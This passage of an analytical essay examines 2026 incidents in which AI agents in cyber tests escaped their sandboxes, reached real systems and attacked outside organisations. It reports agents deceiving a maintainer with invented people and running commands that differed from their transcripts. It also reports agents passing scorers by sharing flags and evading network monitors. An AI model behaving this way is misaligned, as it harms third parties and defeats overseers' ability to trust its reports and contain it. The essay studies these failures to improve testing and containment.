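| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

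AISI's overall rate of one run in 12 is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, and neither is the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not the run gave it any reason to look for real targets. All of AISI's runs had internet access, and some had a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

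The absence of incidents in the other five models doesn't show that they are safe, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model with the same 21% incident rate as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of no incidents in nine independent runs.

In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI used a new test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the same model's rate can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt, so an estimate for ChatGPT based on the July failure rate could be off by a factor of 100. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Both findings are reassuring about customers' use of ChatGPT, but they come from the developer and cover one kind of task.

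### The effect on the measurements

These incidents also cast doubt on the tests in which they happened. A score on ExploitGym is meant to measure one agent working alone, so a score from agents that had shared their discoveries would partly measure the group. Agents that had worked out the flags could have passed without exploiting anything, because the scorer didn't check their method. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained a command different from the one the agent appeared to run. These were small, obvious trials of the technique, but a scorer that reads transcripts depends on the transcripts being accurate.

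A trend across released models would not reveal such problems. If newer models are better at getting round a test's restrictions, their scores could rise partly for that reason and still form a smooth curve. Six faulty runs among 141,006 would barely change an average. The effect could be larger in AISI's comparison of an existing test environment with a new one, because an agent given a faulty prompt might fail a task it could otherwise have solved.

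OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed they had controlled internet access in these tests. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that a Google Gemini model also left a test environment and reached real outside systems. As agents become more capable, testers need to check during the run that the restrictions hold.

### What one case can establish

A single case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. AISI says the behaviour it saw was possible, sustained and new. An average over familiar tests could not have shown this. A detailed case can also suggest causes for researchers to test, such as impossible tasks, shared services and scoring rules that don't penalise cheating.

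An incident report can't establish how common a behaviour is without a count of the occasions on which the behaviour could have occurred. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) makes this point about the July attack, noting that measuring such failures doesn't show how likely a future catastrophe is. People close to the incident drew very different conclusions from it. In November, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe near zero. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. These are personal judgements, and the incident alone can't settle which is closer to the truth.

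The published cases are also a selected sample. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported further cases and a new internal process for reporting them. Later that month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drew on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. A sharp rise in reported incidents after July could therefore reflect more searching as well as worse behaviour, and a curve fitted to the number of reports would not separate the two.

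Some incidents go unnoticed for a long time. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had detected the intrusion. In another case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

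Investigators also depend on what developers give them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that voluntary incident databases usually omit sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that would help identify causes. METR received unredacted transcripts from OpenAI, but their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also had so much material that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the ones doing the analysis had misled it.

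The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a wider inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies address the cause. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's access terms and called for the independence that American transport accident investigators have.

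Hindsight also makes the May messages look like obvious warnings, because an attack followed. To know how informative they were, investigators would need to count similar observations that were not followed by an attack, but they have no reason to collect those when they start from an attack.

### Whether forecasting capability was enough

A defender of the capability trends can fairly reply that forecasters never meant to predict particular events. They predicted that agents would get better at long cyber tasks, agents did, and incidents of this general kind became possible. Someone who took the trends seriously in 2025 would have been less surprised than someone who expected progress to stop.

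This help was limited in AISI's case. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, yet it says that the severity of its agents' behaviour was unexpected, and that it did not revisit an old judgement about internet access quickly enough as capabilities advanced. At that rate, a year-old judgement would have been based on agents that could complete tasks only about a sixth as long. AISI could have used the trend to decide when to review its precautions, but the trend gave no indication that an agent would invent people to deceive a software maintainer.

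The reply also becomes weaker as it gets more general. A prediction that more capable agents will eventually cause some kind of trouble is hard to refute, which is much the same objection that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise to predictions of unspecified new abilities. METR's finding on cheating in long tasks was more useful because it specified a behaviour and the conditions in which it occurred. Testers could have used it to ask how an agent might cheat on a task it couldn't solve.

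### Turning cases into general evidence

The simplest way for developers to learn from an incident is to start measuring the behaviour involved. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, even if A/B test results were good. Its new test of infrastructure compromise covers the behaviour seen in the July attack. Neither test will reveal the next behaviour that developers are not measuring, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble the July attack.

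Staged release, in which a developer gradually gives a system to more people, can reveal behaviour that test designers didn't imagine. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers could give direct feedback before launch. But an early stage may be too small for a rare failure to appear, and someone must recognise any failure that does. The GPT-4o update had already been through a small trial with real users, which failed to flag the problem because sycophantic answers scored well on its measures.

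OpenAI also restarted research in stages after the July attack. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and used smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards. A failure in a smaller run does less damage, but this approach relies on the same assumption as every scaling law, that what holds in a small run will hold in a larger one.

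A safety case makes such assumptions explicit. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's similar scheme, scores support a conclusion only together with assumptions. A safety case for the ExploitGym runs would have had to rest on the assumptions that agents couldn't reach the internet, that they couldn't communicate, and that staff would quickly notice if they did either. All three were false. One incident that contradicts an assumption is enough to show that the argument needs repair, even if investigators don't know how often such incidents occur.

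A safety case can also cover unlisted behaviour if it limits what any behaviour could affect. AISI now says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would both fail once in a million attempts only if their failures were independent. In July, agents combined several unknown flaws and shared what they found, so developers can't assume independence without testing for it.

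A later incident tested some of OpenAI's repairs. On 20 September, according to Mediafax, an agent in training got round network restrictions and reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes, whereas in July agents had unintended internet access for 11 days before an alert led to an investigation. A person began reviewing the September alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also found similar cases whose severity its monitors had underrated. The company has since added two independent layers of blocking and says it won't resume training the model involved.
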